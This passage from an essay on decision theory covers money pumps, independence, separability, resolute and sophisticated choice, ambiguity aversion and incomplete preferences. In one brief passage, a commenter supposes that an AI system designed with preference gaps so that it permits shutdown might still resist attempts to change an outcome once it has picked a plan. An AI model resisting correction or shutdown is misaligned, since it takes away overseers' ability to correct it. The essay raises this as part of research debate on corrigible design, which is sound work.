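| 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

She prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. No utility function can produce both preferences. Let winning $0 have utility 0, $5 million utility 1, and $1 million utility v. The first preference requires v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v must be greater than 10/11. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11v, so v must be less than 10/11.

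We can put the same lotteries in a tree. Ines draws one of 100 tickets. If she draws a ticket from 12 to 100, she gets X. If she draws one from 1 to 11, she chooses between $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. She doesn't yet know which of the eleven tickets she has, so the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

| X | Plan: take the $1 million | Plan: gamble |
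|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 |
| nothing | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 |

Before the draw, Ines wants to take the $1 million if X is $1 million and to gamble if X is nothing. But once she reaches the choice node, she can no longer get X, and her remaining options are the same in both trees. If separability holds, she'll make the same choice in both, so she'll depart from her plan in one of them.

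Suppose she would take the $1 million, and that X is nothing. Before the draw, a dealer offers to lock in the gamble for $1,000. Ines is sophisticated, so she knows that if she refuses and then draws a low ticket, she will take the $1 million. Refusing therefore gets her lottery 3. She prefers lottery 4 even with $1,000 taken off, so she pays.

| Ticket | Pays the dealer | Refuses and gambles | Refuses and takes the $1 million |
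|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| 2–11 | $4,999,000 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 12–100 | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Whatever ticket she draws, Ines ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had refused the offer and gambled. She knew the whole tree in advance, and the lottery she paid for was available to her for free.

If she would gamble at the choice node instead, the dealer can use the tree where X is $1 million. Refusing then gets her lottery 2, so she pays $1,000 to lock in the $1 million, which she could have had for free. If she would be indifferent at the choice node, the dealer can return to the tree where X is nothing and add a bonus to the $1 million there. Even a small bonus makes her take the $1 million, and she still prefers lottery 4 minus the fee to lottery 3 plus the bonus.

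Gustafsson has another argument against Ines, adapted from Howard Raiffa, that doesn't depend on what she would do with a low ticket. A coin decides which of Allais's two choices she faces. On heads, she can have lottery 2 for free or lottery 1 for a small fee. On tails, she can have lottery 3 for free or lottery 4 for the same fee. Given her preferences, she pays the fee either way. Before the coin lands, this gives her a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, in each case minus the fee. If she would refuse to pay either way, she'd have the same chances without the fee.

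Defenders of Allais's pattern can't easily deny that Ines's way of choosing is worse, because even someone who dislikes risk does better with the same prizes at the same probabilities and no fee. Lara Buchak, who defends the pattern, accepts a stronger principle than the one Gustafsson needs here. However, Ines isn't certain to lose in this version, since she does better by paying under some combinations of coin and ticket. The dealer's $1,000 offer leaves her worse off in every case, but to use it we need to predict her choice after the draw.

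### When the probabilities are unknown

Ines knows all her chances, but Ellsberg's subjects don't, and we can't assume that they have probabilities at all. In 1993, Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton took a modified version of Savage's axioms without the sure-thing principle, added assumptions of dynamic consistency, and derived a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. An ambiguity-averse agent has no such function, so if it satisfies their other axioms, it must be dynamically inconsistent.

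Elga and Gustafsson (2026) point out in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that the theorem does not cover agents who violate its other axioms. One of these axioms requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. Some theorists think that rational beliefs can depend on what is at stake, and the theorem does not apply to an agent whose beliefs do. Elga and Gustafsson therefore look for an argument that needs as few assumptions as possible.

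Kim can bet on a fair coin or on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A winning bet pays $100. Kim would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. No probability of red explains both preferences, because red and black would both need a probability below 1/2.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that Kim's preferences are complete and transitive, both now and after she learns something, and that her tastes don't change. Their main assumption, Learning Elimination, is that once she learns something she didn't treat as negligible, only the payoffs compatible with it matter when she compares bets. If you hold tickets in a draw from 1 to 500 and learn that the winning number is 5 or 18, you can compare your tickets by what they pay for 5 and 18.

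Learning Elimination is about preferences after learning, whereas the sure-thing principle is about preferences beforehand. Many theories that reject the sure-thing principle are compatible with Learning Elimination, including Buchak's and the "maxmin" theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. So Elga and Gustafsson aren't assuming what their opponents deny.

### The preference reversal, line by line

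Suppose Kim will learn whether the coin and the ball "match", meaning that they come up heads and red or tails and black.

| Bet | Heads and red (match) | Tails and black (match) | Heads and black (no match) | Tails and red (no match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | wins | loses | wins | loses |
| Red | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| Tails | loses | wins | loses | wins |
| Black | loses | wins | wins | loses |

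The proof then runs as follows.

1. Kim prefers the bet on heads to the bet on red.
2. She prefers the bet on tails to the bet on black.
3. She doesn't treat a mismatch as negligible. Heads and red pay differently only if there is a mismatch, so she would otherwise be indifferent between them, contrary to line 1.
4. She doesn't treat a match as negligible either. Heads and black pay differently only if there is a match, and so do red and tails. If a match were negligible, she'd be indifferent within each of these pairs, and by line 1 she would prefer black to tails, contrary to line 2.
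5. If she learns that there is a match, she will be indifferent between heads and red, since they now pay the same. She will also be indifferent between tails and black.
6. If she learns that there is a mismatch, she will either prefer tails to black or find black at least as good as tails, because her preferences are complete.
7. Suppose that after a mismatch she would prefer tails to black. In that case tails pays the same as red, and black pays the same as heads, so by Learning Elimination she would prefer red to heads. Together with line 5, this means that red will be at least as good as heads whatever she learns. But by line 1, she prefers heads now.
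8. Suppose instead that after a mismatch she would find black at least as good as tails. Together with line 5, this means that black will be at least as good as tails whatever she learns. But by line 2, she prefers tails now.

Either way, Kim knows she will lose one of her preferences, whatever the news is. Someone who seeks ambiguity has the same problem, as we can see by swapping the coin and the ball.

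### Paying to avoid the news

To turn the reversal into a money pump, suppose that in the case in line 7 Kim would pay more than $2 to bet on heads instead of red. She holds the bet on heads, which comes with a $1 charge. A dealer offers to let her keep it for another dollar without hearing whether there is a match. If she refuses, she will find out and can then swap her bet for a bet on red with no charge.

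After either piece of news, red will be at least as good as heads, and therefore better than heads with a charge, so Kim would swap. (Without the charge, heads and red might tie, and we couldn't predict the swap.) Refusing the dealer's offer therefore amounts to choosing red. She prefers heads minus $2 to red, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she'd have had the same bet for a dollar less. In the case in line 8, the dealer uses tails and black instead.

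Kim has paid a dollar to avoid hearing free news. An agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to do this, because it could hear the news and carry out its original plan anyway.

The argument needs only a weak form of backward induction, which makes no assumption about what an agent would do after a mistake. The same form was enough for the Upfront Money Pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz. Suppose Kim rationally refuses the first offer. She can then reach both later nodes without an irrational choice, so she will choose rationally there and take red. Knowing this, she should have paid, so refusing can't be rational. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result about ambiguity requires a stronger form.

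Foresight doesn't cause Kim's problem. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that naive, ambiguity-averse agents can choose dominated plans, but they thought sophisticated choice avoided this. Elga and Gustafsson also describe a tree in which naive agents can be exploited. If Kim is naive and holds a bet on red with a small bonus, she will trade it for a bet on heads with a small charge, planning to keep the new bet. After the news, she trades it for the bet on red without the bonus.

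The result doesn't apply to agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, since they would never pay to avoid it. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that the step from exploitability to irrationality needs further defence, including a proof that agents with suitable preferences are safe from money pumps.

### What each opponent rejects

Machina rejects separability. If Ines chose as his agents do, she would take the $1 million in one tree and gamble in the other, and the dealer would get nothing from her. In Kim's case, the same view means rejecting Learning Elimination, because her preference between the bets would still depend on what she would have won in the ruled-out cases. Resolute choosers can accept Learning Elimination and still keep their money. They may prefer red after hearing the news, but they stick to heads because that was the plan. Buchak and Edward McClennen appeal to resolute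 choice to answer such arguments.

Others give up dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, accepts that agents who violate the sure-thing principle will change their minds, and has them choose by "consistent planning", a form of sophisticated choice that goes back to Strotz. The pumps for Ines and Kim target agents like these. Someone who considers such agents rational has to accept that rational agents can end up paying the fees because they cannot bind their future choices.

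Fay rejects plan reduction. She might pay the dealer too, because she values a single-stage lottery more highly than the same lottery in two stages. But she wouldn't agree that she could have had the same thing for free, since she considers the gamble she could have reached through the tree worse than the one she bought.

Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley reject completeness. In their theories, an agent facing ambiguity may have no preference between two bets without being indifferent between them, so the proof about Kim does not get past line 6. Gustafsson gives separate money-pump arguments against such agents. Defenders of lexicographic preferences, which always put one kind of value before another, can accept all three of Hammond's premises and reject only continuity. They keep independence but have no ordinary expected utility function.

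One can also reject the premise that the agent's rule must cover every tree. Epstein and Martin Schneider later proposed a theory in which the agent's ambiguous beliefs have to fit the order in which it expects to receive news. Such an agent can be dynamically consistent in trees with that order. But if it prefers heads to red and tails to black, and satisfies Learning Elimination, by the proof about Kim it will still reverse a preference in any tree where it learns whether the coin and the ball match.

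## Avoiding exploitation without the sure-thing principle

Ines paid $1,000 to lock in a gamble she could have had for free. She paid because she foresaw that, once she held a low ticket, she would consider only the prizes she could still win and take the $1 million. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen both think a rational agent can have Allais's preferences without losing money this way. Their agents choose the best plan at the start and carry it out, which means giving up separability. But Machina and McClennen disagree about what the agent wants when it reaches the later choice.

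### Risks already borne

Machina's 1989 defence compares risk with consumption. Someone who has had a large lunch may want a light dinner, and it would be odd to tell her to choose dinner as if she hadn't eaten, just because lunch is over. Similarly, Machina thinks that the risk an agent bore of ending up on a branch can affect which further risks it wants to take, even after chance has ruled that branch out.

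His agents therefore keep using their original ranking of whole lotteries. Suppose an agent had a probability p of reaching a choice between A and B, and would otherwise have received C. At the choice node, it prefers A to B exactly when, by its original ranking,

pA + (1−p)C is better than pB + (1−p)C.

The agent knows it can no longer get C, but C stays in the comparison because it was part of the risk the agent took.

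For Ines, p is 0.11, A is the $1 million, B is the gamble on $5 million, and C is X, the prize on high tickets. When X is $1 million, she is in effect comparing lotteries 1 and 2, so she prefers to take the money. When X is nothing, she is in effect comparing lotteries 3 and 4, so she prefers to gamble. In both trees, she wants to do what she planned.

### Carrying out the plan regardless

McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, doesn't require past risks to affect present wishes. On his account, Ines may hold a low ticket and wish for the $1 million, but she still gambles because gambling was part of the plan she judged best before the draw. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets this as cooperation between an agent's successive selves, who share some interests and can't hide their intentions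 from one another.

Suppose that X is nothing, and that the dealer again offers to lock in the gamble for $1,000. Ines could respond in four ways.

| Ines's approach | What she wants with a low ticket | What she does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $1 million | Refuses the offer, then takes the $1 million | Lottery 3 |
| Sophisticated | $1 million | Pays the dealer | Lottery 4 minus $1,000 |
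| Resolute (McClennen) | $1 million | Refuses the offer, then gambles | Lottery 4 |
| Counts past risks (Machina) | The gamble | Refuses the offer, then gambles | Lottery 4 |

The dealer has nothing to sell to Machina's Ines or McClennen's, because both will gamble anyway.

We can extend this to any tree the agent knows in advance. Suppose that at the start an agent ranks a plan P at least as high as every other plan, and then carries it out. If this amounted to a money pump, some other available plan Q would give the agent the same things without the fee, however the chance events turned out. An agent that prefers more money to less would have ranked Q above P, so P couldn't have been a best plan.

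This protects only agents that have a best plan and rank plans by what they lead to. Alex's cyclic preferences may leave him without a best plan. Fay sticks to her plans, but she can still pay the dealer, because she values a lottery less when it comes in two stages.

Ines also has to give something up. In the other pump that Gustafsson aims at her, a coin decides whether she can pay a small fee to swap lottery 2 for lottery 1 (on heads) or lottery 3 for lottery 4 (on tails). A resolute Ines compares four plans before the coin lands. Leaving the fees aside, these are her chances:

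| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Pay on heads only | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Pay on tails only | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| Always pay | 5% | 50% | 45% |

She won't always pay, because that gives her the same chances as never paying. But each of the other plans gives her lottery 2 on heads, lottery 3 on tails, or both, and she would choose neither lottery if she faced that choice on its own. To keep her money, she has to act against at least one of Allais's two preferences in this tree. Machina's Ines does the same, although in his view she then wants the lottery she picks, because what she wants depends partly on the risks she would have faced if the coin had landed the other way.

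### One's own path and the paths not taken

Like Machina, people who value whole histories let the past matter, but they needn't care about paths they did not take.

An agent who maximises expected utility over histories can take the past into account, because it is part of every history still open. But the agent's expected utility leaves out every history that branched off earlier. Changing X from $1 million to nothing changes only what happens on high tickets. If Ines has drawn a low ticket, the same histories are open to her in both trees, so she would make the same choice in both if she maximised expected utility over histories. A utility function over histories therefore can't represent what Ines wants, though it can represent Ann's preference for meat after fish.

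We could try to fix this by describing one of Ines's histories as "drew a low ticket when a high one would have paid nothing". The description of one path would then contain information about another. Assigning utilities to histories doesn't settle whether outcomes may include such information.

### Why foresight isn't enough

A sophisticated chooser can be exploited even though it never abandons its plan. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong essay that defends violations of independence, originally claimed that sophisticated choice was as safe as resolute choice. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that, by the usual definition, an informed agent is the victim of a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even if it never makes a series of trades or changes its mind. Sophisticated Ines makes only one payment, but she could have had the gamble without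 it. The author accepted the correction in a note and concluded that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice isn't.

Another commenter claimed that a dealer could take everything a sophisticated chooser had by changing the terms after each payment. The commenter backed down when someone replied that a dealer could exploit any agent that kept wrongly predicting what would happen next.

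Jaffray shows that unknown probabilities can lead to the same kind of loss. Suppose Kim faces Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. She can immediately take $1 plus a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow. Or she can wait for the coin to land and then choose a bet:

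- after heads, $100 on red, or $100 on black plus $2 for certain
- after tails, $100 on red, or $100 on yellow plus $2 for certain

Once the coin has landed, Kim would bet on red in either case, because $2 isn't enough to make up for the unknown chance of black or yellow. If she is sophisticated, she knows this, so waiting is worth a 1/3 chance of $100 to her. The immediate offer is worth a dollar more, so she takes it. But if she had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, she would have had the same bet with $2 instead of $1, so taking the offer leaves her a dollar worse off however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn.

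A resolute Kim waits and gets the extra dollar. Jaffray then changes the tree so that the immediate offer pays nothing and the second option after tails is black plus $2 instead of yellow. Always betting on black would leave Kim with an unknown chance of winning, so her best plan is to bet on red. After heads she has the same two options in both trees, but she chooses black in the original and red in this one, so her choice depends on the options she would have had after tails.

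Jaffray also asks how much cooperation between successive selves is necessary. Under one modest arrangement, each self makes only choices that belong to at least one undominated plan, where a plan is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. The agent will then never pay merely to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But it can still end up with a dominated plan, because each of its choices may belong to a different undominated one, so the selves have to cooperate more closely.

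Comparing complete plans can also be impractical because an agent may have too many to consider. With ten choice nodes and two options at each, it could have 1,024. Jaffray's solution is to assign positive weights to the possible states of the world and use backward induction to find the plan with the highest weighted payoff. Such a plan can't be dominated. The agent can repeat this with several sets of weights, then use its actual preferences to choose among the resulting plans. The weights work like probabilities but don't have to represent the agent's beliefs.

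### Gustafsson's dilemma

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until someone explains how it works. Thornley summarises the problem as a dilemma. Suppose X is nothing and Ines has drawn a low ticket after planning to gamble. Either she now prefers the $1 million or she doesn't.

If she does, sticking to the plan means acting against her preference. Gustafsson's outcomes include everything the agent cares about, so her preference for the $1 million already takes into account any value she places on seeing a plan through. A defender might reply that gambling is better for her than what she could have expected without the plan. Gustafsson accepts that this may have been a good reason to adopt it. But with the ticket in her hand, Ines can now choose only between the gamble and $1 million, and she prefers the $1 million.

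If she no longer prefers the $1 million, adopting the plan must have changed her preferences. The change saves her money, but only by giving up the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences would be an extra option at the start of the tree. If we include it, we can also attach a cost that makes it unattractive, and the dealer can then exploit her again. He makes the same point about the idea that adopting a plan leaves the agent unable to deviate from it, since binding oneself to a plan, as Ulysses did with ropes, is also an extra option that the agent has to choose.

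Perhaps Ines has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this belongs among her overall preferences, in which case her options are really "gamble and keep to the plan" and "take the $1 million and break the plan". He accepts that preferences over such detailed outcomes could protect her, but he thinks it would be irrational to have them, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply and having made it isn't itself a reason to follow it. He says the same about a preference for not being money-pumped, because once an agent has lost the chance to keep something for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

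Machina's Ines escapes the dilemma. She gambles because she wants to. Her preference depends on the risks in the tree, so she would have it even if she had never adopted a plan. To object to her, Gustafsson has to argue that past risks are as irrelevant as sunk costs. The comparison with lunch only partly answers that argument, because lunch leaves you with a full stomach, while it is less clear what is left of a risk that came to nothing.

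In some cases, a reason to carry out the plan does remain. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, imagine someone who has one indivisible good to give away. She can give it to Rosa, or she can toss a coin between Ben and Gus, with a small loss to whichever wins. (The names are added here.) She cares about giving people fair chances, so she decides to toss the coin. It lands heads. If she considers only who ends up with the good, she should now give it to Rosa and avoid the loss. But Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Ben and Gus have both benefited from having a chance, and that giving the good to Rosa would take this benefit away. So she has a present reason to carry out her plan, and she neither overrides a preference nor acquires a new one. They treat this as a case of what Rabinowicz calls "wise choice". Machina's well-known example of a parent who tosses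 a coin between two children is similar.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to ambiguity. If Kim sticks to a bet because its chances were once known, she gains nothing lasting and ignores what she has since learned. For ambiguity, they would rather give up plan reduction, because someone who expects news about the urn is in a different position from someone who doesn't.

Ines can use their defence for only one of her plans. When X is $1 million, planning to take the money makes her certain of $1 million from the start, and if she gambled after the draw, she would never have been certain of it. But she doesn't need a special reason to take the money if she would take it anyway. She finds it hard to keep her other plan, to gamble when X is nothing, and that plan gave her no certainty to protect.

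A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that an agent that ignores separability passes up something it could have now and would prefer, which looks like the same fault that money pumps expose. Against Machina, the objection assumes what it needs to prove, because his agents don't prefer the option they pass up. McClennen's agents may prefer it, but they still do better than the victim of a money pump in one respect. Sophisticated Ines would rather have the gamble without the $1,000 fee both before and after the draw, whereas resolute Ines regrets her plan only after the draw, and only if she gets a low ticket.

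### Do growth-rate maximisers violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* starts from Hammond's theorem, which it presents as deriving independence from dynamic consistency and separability. An agent that gives up separability can then violate independence without being pumped. The essay doesn't list plan reduction as a premise, though Fay's case shows that the derivation needs it.

The essay's real example of such an agent comes from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with Ole Peters. If you repeatedly bet all your wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails, your expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so you will almost certainly lose about 5% a round in the long run. Ergodicity economics evaluates a bet by the growth that one person would experience over time. This means maximising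 the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, as here, and maximising expected wealth when they add up, as with fixed dollar amounts.

The essay claims that such an agent violates independence because its utility function changes with the process it faces. It also calls the agent resolute, since the agent picks a strategy for the whole series of bets and sticks to it. The essay answers Gustafsson's dilemma by arguing that the agent prefers the highest growth over the whole trajectory at every node, so it never has to act against its preferences or change them.

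Commenters weren't convinced. One pointed out that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. The essay would need to describe a node where the agent carries out a plan that it would reject if it considered the remaining options afresh, but the essay never does. There is no such node when gains and losses multiply, because past bets add the same amount to the logarithm of final wealth whatever the agent does next, so they can't affect its choice.

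The growth of one person's wealth is also a property of a single path, so a utility function over histories can represent an agent's concern for it. The essay conflates evaluating a whole trajectory with evaluating all the branches of a tree together, but only evaluating the branches together conflicts with independence.

Another commenter argued that an agent maximising the expected logarithm of its final wealth would make the same choices as the agent of ergodicity economics and satisfy independence by construction. Its strategy would change with the process while its utility function stayed the same. The author replied that the two agents differ when gains and losses are additive. Suppose someone with $100 can flip a fair coin in such a process to win $90 or lose $80. The agent of ergodicity economics accepts because the flip raises expected wealth by $5, but the agent maximising expected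 log wealth refuses because the flip lowers the expected logarithm. The commenter answered that the difference nearly disappears when bets are small compared with wealth (with $10,000, both agents would accept), and that ignoring risk when bets are large can lead to ruin, which would not maximise growth.

The author also claimed that the preference between two gambles can flip depending on their common component C, because C helps determine whether the whole process is multiplicative or additive. An agent might then refuse the $100 flip with one C and accept it with another, which would violate independence. But we would also need to know how the agent evaluates the flip after learning that it won't get C. If it switches to a rule that ignores C, it isn't resolute.

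A third commenter thought that ergodicity economics violates completeness instead, because no single formula handles both additive and multiplicative bets. The author answered by applying a different formula to each. But one formula gives a growth rate and the other a dollar amount, and the author doesn't explain how to compare them.

The essay also treats the existence of several theories that weaken independence as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley noted that two of them, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, were meant to describe how people choose, not how they should, although Buchak does defend a version of the rank-dependent theory as a norm. Thornley also argued that someone who would be especially disappointed to miss a nearly certain $1 million faces different outcomes in Allais's two choices, so the person's preferences don't violate independence.

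Another commenter noticed a further problem with the essay's explanation of Allais's pattern. The explanation suggests that people can take more risk when the common component is a large safety net, but Allais's subjects take less risk when that component is $1 million and more when it is nothing.

None of this refutes the logical point that an agent can drop independence and still avoid money pumps. The commenter who asked for an example of broken separability agreed with that point, but saw no good reason to want to drop independence.

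### Choosing by the past without complete preferences

Unlike the agents we have considered so far, Leo can't rank every pair of plans. He has an apple, and he would rather keep it than pay ten cents and still have just an apple. He has no preference between an apple and an orange, but he isn't indifferent either, since adding ten cents to one option or subtracting it wouldn't make him prefer either fruit. A dealer offers to swap his apple for an orange, and then to swap the orange back for an apple if Leo pays ten cents. Leo has no objection to either swap, but if he makes both, he will have paid ten cents and still have just an apple.

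Leo's preferences allow this loss but don't force it on him. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. To make agents like Leo opportunistic, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent identifies the plans that its present preferences allow. It may then pick any of these that was never worse, at an earlier point, than another plan it could have followed.

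After the first swap, Leo's present preferences allow him either to keep the orange or to buy an apple. But buying an apple would leave him worse off than if he had kept his original one, so the rule requires him to keep the orange. If he had started with the orange and never had a free apple, he could have accepted the same offer, so what he may do depends on his past as well as his present options.

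Petersen proves that the rule works for any agent whose preferences contain no cycle of the form "A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is better than A", however long the cycle. These are exactly the preferences that we could complete without reversing any of them. Leo's preferences meet this condition, but Alex's don't. In a tree without chance events, even a naive chooser who uses the rule gets only outcomes that were acceptable at the start, and can get any of them. The result also holds with chance events, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. Sophisticated choosers don't need this restriction, but even they can end up with a sure loss if the rule ignores the past.

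Leo never has to act against a preference he has now, because he uses the rule only to choose among options that his preferences leave open. Gustafsson discusses a similar form of resolute choice, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that such resoluteness would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he asks what would be irrational about deviating from the plan. The only thing wrong with Leo's buying an apple was that he could have kept one for free, and he no longer can.

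This is a good objection to the claim that Leo must follow the rule, but a much weaker objection to the claim that he may follow it, and so can keep his incomplete preferences without losing ten cents. By his present preferences, he loses nothing by keeping the orange, and Gustafsson himself notes that the approach, if optional, is compatible with separability.

Another worry is that Leo's preferences are no longer really incomplete. Thornley hopes to use preference gaps like Leo's to design AI systems that allow people to shut them down. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that once such a system had picked a plan, it would act as if its preferences were complete, and might resist attempts to change the outcome. Petersen distinguishes what an agent may do from what it actually does. If a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking toward the water, we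 can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone for the hay. Petersen also considers agents that discover new options along the way. The rule may then forbid some choices between options the agent can't compare. But if the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group always remains open.

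The commenter is right that, whichever fruit Leo ends up with in a single tree, we could find a utility function that ranks it highest. But maximizing a function that ranks the orange above the apple would rule out keeping the apple, which is also permissible for him. So no single utility function represents his preferences.

Gaps like Leo's also cast doubt on independence. Theorists usually represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, so that Leo prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. This satisfies independence, and Petersen relies on it for trees with chance events. Suppose Leo's functions all value an orange at 2 but give an apple different values between 1 and 3, and that the values of fruits add up. Every function then gives a coin flip for two apples or two oranges the same expected utility as one of each,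 so Leo prefers the flip to one of each minus ten cents. He would therefore give up one of each minus ten cents for a lottery, even though he prefers neither of the lottery's prizes to what he gave up.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle that forbids such preferences, and proves that the principle conflicts with independence if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich set of outcomes. The paper presents this conflict as a reason to look for a theory that allows incomplete preferences and drops independence. Petersen's results for chance events would not automatically apply to such a theory.

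### What remains of "must"

According to the backward-induction argument, an agent must have a utility for every complete history to avoid sure losses through foresight. Machina's and McClennen's agents consider where each plan might lead, but the value they give to a plan need not be an expected utility over histories. Leo doesn't even have a complete ranking of histories.

We can get closer to the original conclusion by also requiring separability. An agent who has Allais's preferences and accepts plan reduction can then be made to pay, as sophisticated Ines was. But this doesn't give Leo a utility function. If nothing outside the remaining tree may count against an option, he is free either to buy back his apple or to refuse. To show that his preferences are irrational, we would need a further principle that makes it irrational for him to risk the loss.

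Without separability, the agent doesn't need such a utility function, but it does need a memory. Ines has to remember either her plan or the risks she has run, and Leo has to remember that he once had an apple for free.

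## How much an outcome may include

Ines and Leo let the past influence their choices, but the outcomes they choose between are just sums of money and pieces of fruit. An agent can also make the past part of the outcome, as Eli would if he counted £30 after a risky draw as different from £30 without one. But if an outcome may include anything about how it came about, it is unclear whether the axioms still rule out any behaviour.

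### The parent and the coin

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a parent with two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* points out that such a parent violates the axioms of Harsanyi's argument.

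She also violates independence. Let O be the outcome in which the older child gets the treat, and Y the outcome in which the younger one does. If we mix each with Y at a probability of 1/2, independence requires her to prefer O to Y if and only if she prefers ½O + ½Y to ½Y + ½Y. The first mixture is the coin toss and the second is just Y. She doesn't prefer O to Y, so independence forbids her to prefer the toss to Y, yet she does. No choice of utilities for O and Y can represent her preferences. If both are worth 5 to her, for example, the toss is worth 5 as well.

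Now suppose she tosses the coin and the older child wins. She can hand over the treat or toss again. Before the first toss, she preferred tossing to giving the older child the treat, so if she considered only what lay ahead, she would keep tossing and neither child would ever get the treat. Machina's parent tosses once and accepts the result. In Machina's view, the chance the younger child had still counts, even though that child lost.

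Bradley and Stefánsson appeal to the children's overall chances to explain why she doesn't toss again. If she tossed again only when the older child won, the younger child would have a 3/4 chance of the treat (1/2 from the first toss and 1/4 from the second), so the procedure would be unfair. This explanation works only against a one-sided policy, since a parent who tossed again whoever won would treat the children equally, though she would never finish. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention Nissan-Rozen's suggestion that the treat belongs to the winner once the coin has landed, which covers both cases.

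Many people do even out the chances a second time. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues studied how people divide lottery tickets between two equally deserving households. Ten of the 20 tickets are red and already belong to household A. Most people give all ten blue tickets to household B. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most people split the blue tickets equally. Household A's overall chance of winning is then 75%, because it wins whenever the winning ticket is red and half the time when it is blue.

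These people might just be failing to stick to their plans. To test this, Andreoni and colleagues let subjects commit in advance. About 40% strictly preferred to commit and about 30% strictly preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were especially likely to want flexibility. When subjects had to say beforehand what should happen if a blue ticket won, many still asked for an equal split. The experimenters conclude that the most common attitude is a stable wish to follow a simple rule of equal treatment at each decision, whatever this does to the overall chances.

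### Writing the toss into the outcome

Defenders of independence usually answer that O and Y leave out something the parent cares about. We can describe her outcomes more fully and give them utilities that don't depend on which child gets the treat.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| A child gets the treat because the parent picked that child | 5 |
| A child gets the treat by winning a single fair toss | 6 |
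| A child gets the treat after the parent ignored the first toss and tossed again | 4 |

Tossing the coin is now worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6, while picking a child is worth 5. Once the coin lands, giving the treat to the winner is worth 6 and tossing again is worth 4, so she stops. She satisfies independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of outcomes she could get by picking. She also satisfies separability, because the first toss is part of every outcome she can still reach.

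We have reason to think O and Y were the wrong outcomes even before we apply independence. Suppose the parent could ask the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which child had behaved better, and thought either answer equally likely. If only O and Y matter, the teacher and the coin give her the same lottery, and plan reduction requires her to be indifferent between them, but few parents would be. So someone who uses this example to argue against independence should already have objected to the idea that only the probabilities of O and Y matter. On this view, the parent's outcomes can include the fact that she tossed a coin, because that is a feature of the world she could want to bring about, whereas a 50% probability is not.

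Bradley and Stefánsson would disagree with the last part. They treat chances as objective and independent of anyone's beliefs. A coin toss gives each child a real chance of the treat, whereas a teacher who picks may have made up her mind long ago, even if the parent can't guess which child she chose. They also suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If the treat is worth 1 to a child and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss is worth 1.2 in total and picking is worth only 1. They leave open whether we should then include chances in the outcomes or give up the principle that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state.

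The subjects who split the blue tickets need yet another kind of outcome, one that records whether they treated the households equally each time they had tickets to divide. We know this only from seeing what they chose, which is a problem for the method.

### Any behaviour at all

If we may choose outcomes to fit behaviour, we can describe any agent in any decision tree as maximising expected utility. We assign a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the agent makes the choices it actually makes, and 0 to every other history. Its behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, and no plan can do better. By this measure, Alex maximises expected utility when he pays $3 for the computer he started with.

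Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson on this danger. Samuelson wrote that if he met every counterexample to an axiom by moving to a space with more dimensions, one could fairly call his theories "irrefutable and meaningless".

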